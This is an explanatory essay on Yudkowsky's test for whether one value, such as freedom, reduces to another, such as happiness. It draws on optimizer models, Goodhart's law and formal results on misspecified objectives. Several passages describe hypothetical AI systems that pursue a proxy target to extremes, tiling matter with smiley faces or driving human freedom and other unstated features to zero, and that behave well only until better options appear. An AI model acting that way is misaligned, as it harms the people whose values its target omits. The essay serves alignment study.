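# Testing whether one value reduces to another by searching for better strategies

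## What does it mean to say that one value reduces to another?

Many people hold that freedom matters because it makes people happy. On this view, a free press, a choice of career and the right to move house are worth having because they make life feel better. Philosophers call this kind of claim a reduction. To reduce freedom to happiness is to say that people value freedom only because, and only so far as, it brings about happiness. People make similar claims about friendship, knowledge, health and justice, and anyone who accepted all of them would conclude that only happiness matters in itself.

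Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, set out a test for claims that one value reduces to another in *Complexity of value*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays. The search step is to imagine a very powerful agent whose only aim is happiness, and ask whether it would still choose freedom after looking for better ways to produce happiness. The verdict step is to look at what the agent would choose instead and judge whether anything of value has been lost.

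### Final and instrumental value

*Towards an Account of Basic Final Value* (Perrine, 2023) gives money as the standard example of something valuable because of what it leads to, and happiness and pleasure as likely examples of things valuable for their own sake. The first kind of value is instrumental and the second is final. Many philosophers call final value intrinsic value, and writers on AI often call it terminal value.

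The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* illustrates the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that they get what they need, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. If we keep asking, at some point we can only answer that something is just good. That thing has final value, and the earlier things in the chain are good because of it.

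A thing has instrumental value only as long as it helps bring about something else of value. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes someone who pockets the car keys to drive to a supermarket for chocolate, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The keys themselves haven't changed, but they no longer lead to chocolate, so the shopper takes them back out of the pocket and orders a chocolate pizza by phone.

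A thing can have both instrumental and final value. The moral philosopher William Frankena, in *Ethics* (1973), treats knowledge as good both in itself and for its results. A visit to the dentist is good as a means but bad in itself. So a finding that freedom makes people happy would show that freedom has instrumental value, but would leave open whether it also has final value. Yudkowsky makes this point in another 2007 essay, *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. For all value to reduce to happiness, happiness must be the only consequence that counts. It is not enough for happiness to play a part in most decisions, or even to be the most important consequence in every decision.

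### What an optimizer is

An optimizer is a person, program or process that searches among options for the one that scores highest on some target. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes about the simplest one possible. This optimizer has a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a number for how good each outcome is (its utility), and the probability of each outcome given each action. To score an action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then it picks the action with the highest score.

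Suppose the system is deciding whether to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't, so the two actions have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the system chooses penicillin. Penicillin has no utility of its own in this calculation. It affects the choice only by changing her probability of survival, and if the two probabilities were reversed, the system would withhold the drug.

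A happiness optimizer is the same device with utilities that depend only on happiness. Freedom can enter its calculation only as penicillin does, by making a good outcome more likely. If the value of freedom reduces to happiness, this is exactly how freedom should be treated, which is why it is useful to imagine such an optimizer. How much it can achieve depends on its option set, the strategies it can find and carry out. A stronger optimizer has a larger option set.

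### Three things the claim can mean

"You do A to get B" is ambiguous, and much of the appeal of reductions comes from that ambiguity. For example, a care home might start letting its residents decide when to eat and go to bed.

The modest reading is that giving the residents a little more freedom makes them a little happier. The home could check this by asking them how they feel before and after the change.

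A stronger reading is that the best available way to make the residents happy includes letting them choose. This compares the new policy with everything else the home could do with the same staff and money, such as serving better food, arranging more visitors or trying a different medicine. A single new alternative could make the claim false, even if choosing their own bedtime still cheered the residents as much as before.

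Another claim is that freedom adds nothing of value once happiness is fixed. If the residents of two homes are equally happy for equally long, but the staff make every decision in one of them, someone who reduces freedom to happiness has to say that neither home is better as far as the residents' freedom is concerned. In symbols, the value of an outcome *V*(*a*, *b*) depends only on *b*, where *a* is the amount of freedom and *b* is the amount of happiness.

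Only this last claim is a reduction of value. The other two are about causes, and someone who values freedom for its own sake can accept both. The claims are connected, though, because if freedom had no value beyond the happiness it brings, there would be no reason to regret losing it when another arrangement brought more happiness. Yudkowsky's test looks for such arrangements.

A reduction also needs a target that is defined independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who claims that a mother helps her son only for the happiness of believing that he is well. Asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she did it because of the feeling of importance she attached to the decision. "Happiness" now means whatever moved the mother to act, rather than a state she ends up in. The reduction has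 become empty, because no possible behaviour could count against it.

Broad words cause a similar difficulty. Philosophers who think that all values come down to one are called monists, and those who think there are several are called pluralists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) warns that a theory with well-being as its only value may be monist in name only, since "well-being" may stand for a bundle such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. If someone includes freedom in the bundle, it is part of the target and no longer a means to it. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, treated knowledge in this way. Frankena reports that Mill held that people first seek knowledge as a means to happiness, but may come to seek it for its own sake, and that it is then a part of their happiness. This may be a sensible view of happiness, but it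 does not show that knowledge is valuable only as a means.

### Frankena's list

There may be many final values. Frankena's textbook has a well-known list of candidates, eighteen lines long, that includes life and health, pleasure, happiness, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love and friendship, the just distribution of goods, achievement, self-expression, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks it among the most comprehensive lists suggested, but notes that it leaves out wild nature and animal species, which some people now value for their own sake.

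Yudkowsky introduces the list as a record of what many cultures and people seem to value for its own sake. Frankena describes it more narrowly, as the candidates philosophers have considered when asking what it is rational to desire for its own sake, and adds that the items overlap and that more could be added. The list is therefore poor evidence of what humanity at large values, but better evidence that careful people looking for things good in themselves have found a great many that seem to qualify.

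Many items on this list help to produce others. Health makes achievement easier, for example, and friendship brings pleasure. It is therefore natural to suspect that several of the eighteen are there only as means to the rest. Philosophers who have gone through such lists disagree widely about which items to keep. According to Frankena, Nicolai Hartmann kept everything. W. D. Ross kept a handful of goods and ranked virtue above knowledge and knowledge above pleasure. Henry Sidgwick kept only pleasure. His position is hedonism, the view that pleasure or happiness is the only final value. All three thought carefully about much the same material, so inspection alone does not seem to settle which values reduce to others.

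Frankena also reduced the list. On reflection, he was willing to keep every item, provided that what counts as good is the experience of it, but he suggested that two features make such experiences good: satisfaction and excellence by some standard. On this view, an experience without satisfaction has no final value, and excellence makes an experience better than its pleasantness alone would. This is a different kind of reduction, because a gymnast's routine, for example, is an instance of excellence rather than a means of producing it. Showing that freedom is more than a means to happiness would therefore not count against Frankena's account.

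### The test and the thesis behind it

The test appears in an article that Yudkowsky and other editors last updated on 14 April 2016, in a passage about the items on Frankena's list. Yudkowsky writes that arguments of the form "you do A to get B" usually fail when one looks for "third alternatives". Adding some freedom can make a human being somewhat happier, so a weak happiness optimizer might well increase freedom, but it doesn't follow that a pure and powerful one would. For an agent that cares about happiness and not about freedom, the best outcome is "a large number of brains set to maximum happiness". Yudkowsky's general advice is to "look for further C-strategies that might maximize B even better than A" rather than stop at the first case in which an optimizer for B might use A.

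Yudkowsky claims only that such reductions "often" fail. He asserts his example without working out what would in fact maximize happiness. He describes the search but leaves the verdict almost entirely to readers, whom he expects to find the brains a poor exchange for human life as people know it.

The test was meant to support a larger thesis, also called complexity of value, that human values cannot be compressed into a simple rule. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that must act well without consulting humans further, so its makers have to write down everything that matters in advance. If freedom, friendship and knowledge were only means to happiness, the makers could leave them out and rely on the AI to pursue them wherever they were useful, so each successful reduction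 would shorten the specification. According to the Arbital article, Frankena's list would not fit on one page of code. The test is meant to block the most obvious way of making it fit, which is to reduce some of the values to others.

The thesis has three parts. Intrinsic complexity is the claim that what humans value consists of many independent facts, which no single simple rule generates. Incompressibility is the claim that attempts to replace those facts with an elegant principle fail, as Yudkowsky thinks Jeremy Bentham's attempt with pleasure did, and that no simple instruction to an AI would happen to produce good outcomes. Fragility is the claim that a specification with a small part missing can lose most or all of the value. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to getting nine of the ten digits right when dialling a friend's phone number, which does not connect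 the caller to someone 90 per cent similar to the friend.

The test is most relevant to intrinsic complexity, which a second example also illustrates. Yudkowsky imagines explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human being in a simulated world. Each correction adds a preference that the earlier ones did not imply, so even a single item on Frankena's list may need a long description.

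Yudkowsky also gives a counting argument for incompressibility. There are far fewer short strings of data than long ones, so most long strings have no short description. Of all strings 1,000 bytes long, fewer than one in 2<sup>79</sup> could be shortened to 990 bytes. (The article's figure of 1 in 1,024 fits a saving of ten bits, not ten bytes.) But this argument applies to strings picked at random. Human values came from evolution and culture, and a fairly simple process can produce something that looks complicated. The LessWrong Wiki gives a better reason for doubting that values compress, which is that natural selection built separate drives into people, and those drives keep operating whether or not they still serve reproductive success.

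The test gives little support to the claim that value is fragile. Freedom and good reputation might both be final values, neither reducible to happiness or to the other, yet a world without good reputation might still be nearly as good as one with it.

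## How does the search for a better strategy test such a claim?

The test starts from a claim of the form "A matters only because it brings about B". In the care home, A could be the residents' control over their own day and B their happiness. Someone who believes this will usually have a few arrangements in mind, such as a fixed timetable, a timetable with some choices, and full control. If full control makes the residents happier than the others do, it seems to follow that anyone who cared only about happiness would give it to them.

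Next, we add more strategies to the list, including ones that nobody in the home would welcome. The managers could also try better food, more visitors, mood-lifting drugs, or an electrode in the pleasure centre of each resident's brain. We pick the strategy that produces the most happiness, call it C, and check how much control the residents still have under it. If they still run their own day, the search has failed to separate happiness from freedom. If the electrode produces the most happiness and the residents lie in bed all day, the search has succeeded, and we then judge life in that home.

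### Imagined options and actual options

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* supplies a notation for the search, designed for a programmer choosing an AI's goal. *U* is the goal, and *V* is the programmer's own standard of what is good. The programmer imagines a set of options, Π<sub>N</sub>, and finds that π<sub>1</sub> has the highest expected *U* among them. π<sub>1</sub> is also good by *V*, so the programmer concludes that an AI maximizing *U* would do good.

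But the AI chooses from the options it actually has, Π<sub>M</sub>. That set contains π<sub>1</sub>, but it also contains an option π<sub>0</sub> that the programmer never thought of, with

E[*U* | π<sub>0</sub>] > E[*U* | π<sub>1</sub>],

where E[*U* | π] is the amount of *U* to expect from option π. The AI therefore chooses π<sub>0</sub>, which may be terrible by the standard of *V*. For example, a programmer might tell an AI to produce smiles, expecting it to make people happy, when it could get far more smiles by turning all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces. Arbital also applies the scheme to a real proposal, Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that an AI should maximize its compression of sensory data.

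In the care home, *U* is happiness, π<sub>1</sub> is giving the residents control, and π<sub>0</sub> is C, the electrode. The programmer wants to avoid a gap between *U* and *V*, but the test uses it as evidence. If *V* were just happiness, an option with more happiness would also have more *V*. So if the electrode scores higher than giving control on happiness but lower on *V*, *V* must include something besides happiness.

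Arbital adds a third set, Π<sub>L</sub>, for the options an AI has while its makers are still developing it. The AI may behave well throughout this period because π<sub>0</sub> is not yet available. Everyday experience of freedom and happiness is limited in the same way. Care homes have mostly chosen among menus, timetables and visiting hours, and within that range, giving residents more control may well be one of the best ways to make them happy. That experience is good evidence about Π<sub>L</sub>, but the reduction has to hold for every option, including those no care home has had.

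People who run the test in their heads can only enlarge Π<sub>N</sub>. Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* (2016) points out that advanced agents search more possibilities than people do, so attempts to picture them all deserve little trust. A single workable C is enough to show that freedom is not the best route to happiness, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is, since a better searcher might succeed.

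A defender of the reduction may want to rule C out. They can fairly object that electrodes would leave the residents numb rather than happy, because C would then score badly on the target itself. But if they object that the residents would have no say in their lives, they have added freedom to the target and given up the reduction. Ruling out one option may not help much anyway. Arbital notes that when a designer blocks π<sub>0</sub>, the next-best option is often very similar. If electrodes were forbidden, the managers might use a drug with the same effect.

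### A budget for freedom and stimulation

A small calculation shows how an optimizer can abandon freedom even though freedom always makes people happier. Suppose that a happiness maximizer has a budget *r* to divide between freedom *f* and direct stimulation of the brain *s*, and that total happiness is

*H* = 2√*f* + *ks*, with *f* + *s* = *r*.

The number *k* measures how effective stimulation is. At any level of freedom, spending slightly more on it adds happiness at a rate of 1/√*f*. This rate is always positive, but it shrinks as freedom grows, while stimulation adds happiness at the constant rate *k*. The maximizer therefore buys freedom until the two rates are equal, which happens when *f* = 1/*k*², and spends the rest on stimulation. If 1/*k*² is more than the whole budget, everything goes on freedom. With a budget of 4, the results are:

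| Effectiveness of stimulation, *k* | Best amount of freedom, *f* | Freedom's share of the budget | Total happiness, *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 6.25% | 8.5 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.25% | 40.1 |

The maximizer seems to favor freedom when stimulation is weak, but with the same goal it spends almost nothing on freedom when stimulation is powerful. Yet in every row, people would be happier with a little more freedom and the same amount of stimulation. In the last row, doubling freedom from 0.01 to 0.02 would add about 0.083 to total happiness, but spending the same money on stimulation would add 0.1. If we asked people how they felt before and after a small increase in freedom, we would find a benefit at every value of *k* and could not tell which row they were in.

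A larger budget has a similar effect. With *k* = 1, the maximizer buys one unit of freedom whether its budget is 4 units or 100, so freedom's share of the budget falls from 25 per cent to 1 per cent.

Freedom never reaches zero in this example, because a small enough first amount of it always adds more happiness than the same money spent on stimulation. It would fall further if it added nothing to happiness. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several features that a person values, where limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot maximizes a target that mentions only some of these features. They prove that if the robot's efforts settle into a final state, every feature missing from the target ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower an unmentioned feature slightly, use the resources to raise a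 mentioned one, and score higher. *Edge instantiation* credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the same general observation, and illustrates it with an optimizer for human safety that drives human freedom to zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that such an end state may not even be bad. Whether it is bad depends on how much the missing features matter compared with the ones the robot increased, which is a question for the verdict step.

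### When freedom is indispensable

The maximizer behaves very differently if happiness follows another formula:

*H* = *k* · *f*<sup>*a*</sup> · *s*<sup>1−*a*</sup>, where *a* is between 0 and 1.

Here, people with no freedom have no happiness, however much stimulation they receive. An extra unit of freedom adds *aH*/*f*, and an extra unit of stimulation adds (1−*a*)*H*/*s*. These are equal when the maximizer spends a fraction *a* of the budget on freedom, whatever the value of *k*. If *a* is one half and the budget is 4, the maximizer buys 2 units of freedom whether *k* is 0.5 or 10, even though total happiness rises from 1 to 20.

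Which of the two cases holds depends on how easily stimulation can replace freedom. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the best ratio of two things changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Making stimulation more effective has the same effect as lowering its price. If the elasticity is above 1, as it always is in the first formula, stimulation takes a growing share of the budget as it becomes more effective. In the second formula the elasticity is exactly 1, so the shares stay fixed.

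When the elasticity is below 1, improving the alternative to freedom can make a happiness maximizer spend more on freedom. Suppose that *H* = 1/(1/*f* + 1/(*ks*)), so that whichever ingredient is scarcer limits happiness. The best ratio of freedom to stimulation is then √*k*. Freedom gets half the budget when *k* = 1 and 91 per cent when *k* = 100, because a little stimulation is now so effective that freedom has become the limiting ingredient.

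Whether a powerful happiness maximizer would abandon freedom depends on whether anything else can do for happiness what freedom does, so mathematics alone can't settle it. Someone who thinks that nobody can be happy without some control over their life is assuming that the second or third formula is right. That is a strong assumption, because both formulas describe a world with only two things to spend money on. A drug that made people happy without any freedom would be a third, and its contribution would add to the total, as stimulation does in the first formula. If the drug were effective enough, the maximizer would spend most of the budget on it. Freedom is safe only if it is indispensable in every strategy the maximizer can find, not just the familiar ones.

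### Why people stop searching too early

A test of a reduction should search for the best option, because what a pure happiness maximizer would do depends on it. Kunda (1990) describes the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people decide how good an option they need and take the first one that meets that level. Satisficing is often sensible, for example when choosing a house, but it is a poor way to test a reduction because a merely good option doesn't reveal what the maximizer would do.

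People also stop searching because they like the answer they have reached. Yudkowsky calls this motivated stopping in *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (2007). Someone with a hidden reason to favour the current best option also has a hidden reason to end the search. He suggests being suspicious when the conclusion is comfortable and more evidence is still easy to gather, for instance when the person hasn't spent five minutes by the clock trying to think of something better.

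Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) applies the idea to people who think that all values derive from one. Such a person might propose that a superintelligent AI should simply maximize complexity. When asked about a mother's love for her children, the person replies that the AI would notice how complex the relationship is and encourage it. Yudkowsky answers that an agent really looking for complexity would go on to ask whether anything else was more complex.

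He also thinks that the direction of the argument reveals what the speaker values. A person who valued only complexity would defend a mother's love by pointing out how much complexity it adds. Instead, the speaker defends complexity by pointing out that it leads to love, which suggests that love was what mattered all along. Similarly, the slogan "Maximize happiness, and people will be free" appeals mainly to those who already care about freedom. This is a useful clue but not proof, because a speaker may mention freedom only to win over an audience that cares about it.

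There is experimental evidence that people's wishes affect when they stop looking. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot, 2019), 84 people watched televisions and telephones go by on a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. Each factory occasionally made the other product. They received a bonus whenever they were in the factory they had "invested" in, whatever they guessed, and a separate reward for guessing correctly, so wishful thinking could only reduce their earnings. They still looked at fewer items before deciding they were in the factory they wanted than before deciding they were in the other one. They misjudged 31 per cent of the unwanted factories and 25 per cent of the wanted ones, and a second study with 92 people found the same pattern. The effect is modest, and it concerns a question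 of fact with two possible answers. A search for strategies has no fixed list of answers, so there is probably more opportunity for a wish to end it early.

### Why the better option may never come to mind

Some people never start searching. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* offers several speculative explanations. The simplest is that people confuse what helps with what is best. They notice that freedom increases happiness and conclude that a happiness maximizer would provide it, as if the maximizer wanted only some happiness and would be satisfied with whatever amount freedom produced.

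Another explanation is that minds look for options they would like. Someone trying to open a stuck jar doesn't think of dynamite, and someone asked how to make people happy doesn't think of brains in vats, even though the question was only about happiness. Arbital raises the objection that chess players routinely look for moves that would be bad for them, because their opponents may play those moves. It replies that taking another agent's point of view may require a deliberate effort, and that people find it easier to imagine an opponent who wants to win than an agent with a goal no human ever had.

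A third explanation is that people have practice persuading others that what they want serves the other person's goal. For example, an employee who wants a raise might tell the boss that it would be good for the project. People who argue this way may not welcome a better way to serve that goal, because it competes with what they want. This could explain why some people still resist C after hearing of it, which simple oversight could not explain.

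Psychologists have since found good evidence that liking affects which options people think of. Morris, Phillips and colleagues, in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, asked people to imagine that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner, and then listed every food that had come to mind. The 185 people in the analysis rated 66 per cent of the foods they listed as above average in general, but only 49 per cent as above average for someone with those restrictions. General liking was also a much stronger predictor than suitability of whether a food came to mind.

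Moral disapproval seems to have a similar effect. Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, found that adults tend at first to treat immoral acts as impossible, even when they can see on reflection that the acts are possible. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the result. This is a problem for the search step, which often depends on options that most people would find repugnant.

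People can overlook the best option even when morality has nothing to do with it. *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning* (Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which trains could smash cargo. In some rounds the best move was to push less valuable cargo in front of a train to save valuable cargo, which had never been worth doing in the practice rounds. Players found the best move in 62.5 per cent of these rounds, compared with 94 to 96 per cent of the others. Some of the other rounds required sacrificing less valuable cargo by flipping a switch, so an unwillingness to make sacrifices can't explain the difference. Players solved 37 per cent of the pushing rounds when they had only seven seconds to finish, and 60 per cent when they had to wait seven seconds before moving.

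A computer planner that used past experience to decide which moves to examine had the same weakness. The researchers attribute this weakness to what the practice rounds taught. That explanation fits the planner, because training made it worse at the pushing problems. The evidence for people is less clear. In a further experiment under time pressure, players who skipped the practice rounds did about as badly on these problems as players who completed them, so something other than practice must also have kept players from thinking of the move.

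People can overcome the habit. In Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger (2024), *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve*, players had to work out which pieces fitted a block puzzle. They usually thought first about the pieces that looked most valuable, but switched to the bad ones when the game made those more useful to know about. Anyone running the test can likewise list ways of producing happiness that they would hate.

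The opposite mistake is what Yudkowsky calls motivated continuation, the habit of asking for more evidence because the existing evidence supports an unwelcome conclusion. Someone who dislikes a reduction might search for C, find nothing, and insist forever that a better strategy must exist. They may be right, but until they can describe one, nobody can judge its outcome.

### What the verdict can prove

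If value depends on happiness alone, and more happiness is always better, then whichever of two outcomes has more happiness must be better. A single exception refutes this. If the home with electrodes contains more happiness than the home where residents run their own day, but is worse, then something besides happiness matters.

C therefore only has to produce more happiness than freedom does, not the most happiness possible. The brains set to maximum happiness in Arbital's example can serve as an exception if they would be happier than free people, though a happiness maximizer might build something else.

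The test depends, however, on the judgment that the outcome is worse even if the residents are happy. Someone who rejects the electrodes because they doubt that the residents would really be happy has not found an exception to the reduction. Someone who feels disgust at first but doesn't, on reflection, think the outcome is worse hasn't found one either. A committed hedonist can also accept that the reduction and the judgment conflict, and give up the judgment.

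Preferring C proves much less than rejecting it. Someone might value happiness and freedom separately, and count each unit of freedom as worth five units of happiness. In the first budget example with *k* = 10, spending everything on freedom gives 4 units of freedom and 4 of happiness, which this person values at 24. The happiness maximizer's choice gives 0.01 units of freedom and 40.1 of happiness, worth 40.15. This person cares a great deal about freedom for its own sake, but still prefers the maximizer's choice because the gain in happiness outweighs the loss of freedom. Only someone who counted a unit of freedom as worth more than about nine units of happiness would reject the maximizer's choice.

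With *k* = 1, the maximizer's choice gives 1 unit of freedom and 5 of happiness. The same person values this at 10 and rejects it for full freedom, which they value at 24. Anyone who counts a unit of freedom as worth more than a third of a unit of happiness will also reject it. The less spectacular C is therefore a much better test of whether a person values freedom. Enormous amounts of happiness make a thought experiment vivid, but they can also outweigh the other things a person cares about.

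The most informative comparison keeps happiness equal. With *k* = 1, spending the whole budget on freedom gives 4 units of happiness, and so does spending it all on stimulation. A person who cares only about happiness must be indifferent between the two, while anyone who values freedom at all for its own sake will prefer to spend the budget on freedom. Indifference here is better evidence for the reduction than a preference for C would be, though freedom might still matter at some other level of happiness.

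This comparison works even when freedom is indispensable and the search finds nothing better. In the second formula, with *a* at one half, a happiness maximizer always keeps 2 units of freedom, so we can't tell from its choice whether freedom has value beyond the happiness it brings. But 1 unit of freedom with 3 of stimulation produces the same amount of happiness as 3 units of freedom with 1 of stimulation. We can ask which of these is better without assuming that any optimizer would choose either.

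The two outcomes should also differ as little as possible in other ways. Residents who lie in bed with electrodes in their brains have lost friendships, hobbies and knowledge of the world as well as freedom. Judging their home to be worse shows that happiness isn't the only thing that matters, but the missing value could be friendship, and freedom could still be only a means. A fairer comparison would be between two homes with the same food, visitors and activities, where residents choose their activities in one and staff choose for them in the other. If the first still seems better, freedom is the most likely reason, as long as the person judging pictures both groups as equally happy.

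## Why can two quantities that rise together part ways under optimization?

The formula we chose for the budget example made freedom and happiness diverge. The usual evidence that they rise together is that people with more freedom tend to be happier. But this correlation only describes the options people have tried so far. An optimizer picks the option with the most happiness, which may be one nobody has tried.

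This is a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several mechanisms behind the law. Most work on it concerns a proxy, a measurable target used in place of what is wanted. Here, the optimizer targets happiness, *B*, and we want to know what happens to freedom, *A*.

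### Imperfect correlation

Suppose we score a million options for freedom and for happiness. Each score counts standard deviations above or below the average, both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.8. The happiest option will score about 4.86 on happiness. Its freedom will on average be lower, because

E[*A* | *B* = *b*] = ρ*b*,

which gives 0.8 × 4.86, or about 3.9.

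Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart. An option can score high on happiness because of its freedom or because of other things, and choosing the highest-scoring option selects for both. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of drafting a basketball team by height. Tall players are better than average, but the tallest are not as good as a naive coach would expect from their height.

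The gap between the happiest option's happiness and freedom scores widens as the search covers more options. The happiest of a hundred options scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average on happiness and 2.0 on freedom, a gap of half a standard deviation. With a million options, the gap is nearly one standard deviation, but the happiest option's freedom score is also almost twice as high. The chance that this option has less freedom than average is below one in a billion. Even if the correlation were only 0.3, it would have more freedom than average more than nine times in ten.

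The correlation between happiness and freedom weakens at the extreme, falling to only about 0.24 among the happiest one in a million options. Small differences in happiness within this group barely help predict which option is freer, but all of the options still tend to be very free.

Imperfect correlation therefore can't show that a happiness maximizer would abolish freedom. It does provide two options to compare in the verdict step. Of the million options, the freest scores 4.86 on freedom and about 3.9 on happiness, and the happiest has those scores reversed. Anyone who judges the freest option better has found an exception to the reduction without needing an example that involves electrodes. But both options are so good that it would be hard to judge between them with confidence.

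### Correlation without the right cause

Demski and Garrabrant describe someone who tries to make it rain by carrying an umbrella. Umbrellas and rain go together, but carrying an umbrella doesn't cause rain. Similarly, freedom and happiness might rise together because money buys both. If so, and an optimizer found a way to make people happier without making them richer, we would have no reason to expect them to be freer. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart.

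Someone who reduces freedom to happiness will reply that freedom causes happiness. They may be right, but making people happier doesn't necessarily make them freer. If residents of a care home are happier because they control their own day, giving them more control will make them happier still. A mood-lifting drug will also make them happier, but it won't give them more control. Manheim and Garrabrant also include this case, in which a measure has several causes and the goal is related to only some of them. It explains why freedom might fail to rise with happiness, but not why it would fall.

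### Leaving the familiar range

In extremal Goodhart, the link between two quantities breaks down when optimization goes beyond the range in which people observed it. Demski and Garrabrant compare regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. In the basketball example, which is regressional, the trend still holds for the tallest players, with some noise, while in the extremal case the trend itself may no longer hold.

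One way this can happen is that the observed relationship was too simple. Suppose that freedom really depends on happiness as follows:

*A* = *B* − *B*³/100.

Among options that score between −2 and 2 on happiness, the second term never exceeds 0.08, so the relationship would probably look like a straight line in a survey. But freedom peaks when happiness reaches about 5.8, returns to average at 10, and is more than five standard deviations below average at 12. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency and say it is common in machine learning, where a simple curve may fit the data well only because the more complex terms are small in the observed range.

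The other possibility is a change of regime, in which different processes operate in different ranges. Their example is wind, whose relationship with height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Their formula, with our letters, is

*A* = *B* + *x* when *B* ≤ *t*, and *A* = *B* + *y* when *B* > *t*.

Better food and more choice might raise happiness in a care home up to the threshold *t*, while raising it further might require direct brain stimulation. If *x* is 0, *y* is −9 and *t* is 5, freedom drops from 5 to −4 as happiness passes the threshold. Freedom and happiness rise together perfectly on each side of the threshold, so a researcher who studied only ordinary care homes would see no sign of the drop, however carefully they measured.

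Extremal Goodhart is the best reason not to rely on everyday experience when running the test. Outside the familiar range, happiness might come with much less freedom than the old trend predicted, or with more, and extremal Goodhart doesn't determine which.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a reason to expect the worse case. It considers an AI that maximizes an approximation of what its designer wants, in a world where nearly all possible outcomes are worthless but random behaviour is fairly harmless. It proves that the approximation must contain a great deal of information about the designer's wishes for the AI to do better than a set safety threshold. The amount is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by 1/*p*, where *p* is the highest chance that any particular outcome is attainable. If *p* is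 one in a million, the designer needs about a million times the information that would pick out one safe outcome, because the AI needs a fallback whenever its preferred outcome is out of reach.

A similar argument would apply to freedom if the target had nothing to do with it, since most ways of arranging matter contain no free people and optimizing such a target would probably lead to one of those. But happiness is related to freedom, because arranging for happiness at least requires minds, and some free people are happy. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. A second version assumes instead that outcomes fall into known groups of equal value, with no connection between the groups. Freedom is more predictable than either version assumes. Marklund and colleagues also prove a favourable result, which they call Goldilocks'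 Law. If some default ways of behaving turn out better than others, then even a target with very little information about the designer's wishes can improve on the default, provided the AI stays close enough to that default.

*Correlated Proxies* makes this idea of staying close precise. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a correlation *r* between the target and the goal under ordinary behaviour, and proves that

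gain in *A* ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in *B* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)].

Both gains are in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the new behaviour departs from ordinary behaviour. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and happiness is normally distributed. If we choose at random from the happiest quarter of ordinary options, happiness rises by 1.27 and χ² is 3, so freedom must rise by at least 0.29, whatever the shape of the relationship. If we choose from the happiest tenth, χ² is 9, which is just large enough that freedom is no longer guaranteed to rise. If we choose something that ordinary behaviour never produces, such as the electrodes, χ² is infinite.

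The happiest options may still have more freedom than average, even though the correlation alone doesn't guarantee it. If both quantities are normally distributed, the happiest tenth of options have about 1.4 standard deviations more freedom than average.

### Competition for resources

Freedom can also fall because something else needs the same resources. For example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, a robot that settles into a final state leaves every feature missing from its target at the lowest possible level. Whether the theorem applies to freedom depends on those conditions.

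Formally, a state of the world, *s*, is a list of *L* attributes. A person's utility, *U*, rises with every attribute, while the robot's target depends on only *J* of them and rises with each. A state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every attribute, so more of one attribute leaves less room for the others.

Whether the person loses depends partly on the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a website that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the target contains only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, the robot ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. Utility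 therefore falls if the website began near the best state, but rises if it began with a total of 12.

A second theorem gives a condition under which loss is certain. Suppose that, for any level of utility, moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. Then optimizing an incomplete target will eventually push utility below any chosen level, as long as an ignored attribute can fall low enough. Without the condition, this outcome is not guaranteed for every incomplete target. Diminishing returns satisfy the condition in a large class of cases. The utility each attribute adds per unit of resources must fall toward zero, utility and resource use must both be sums of separate contributions from each attribute, and increasing an attribute must always take more than a negligible amount of resources.

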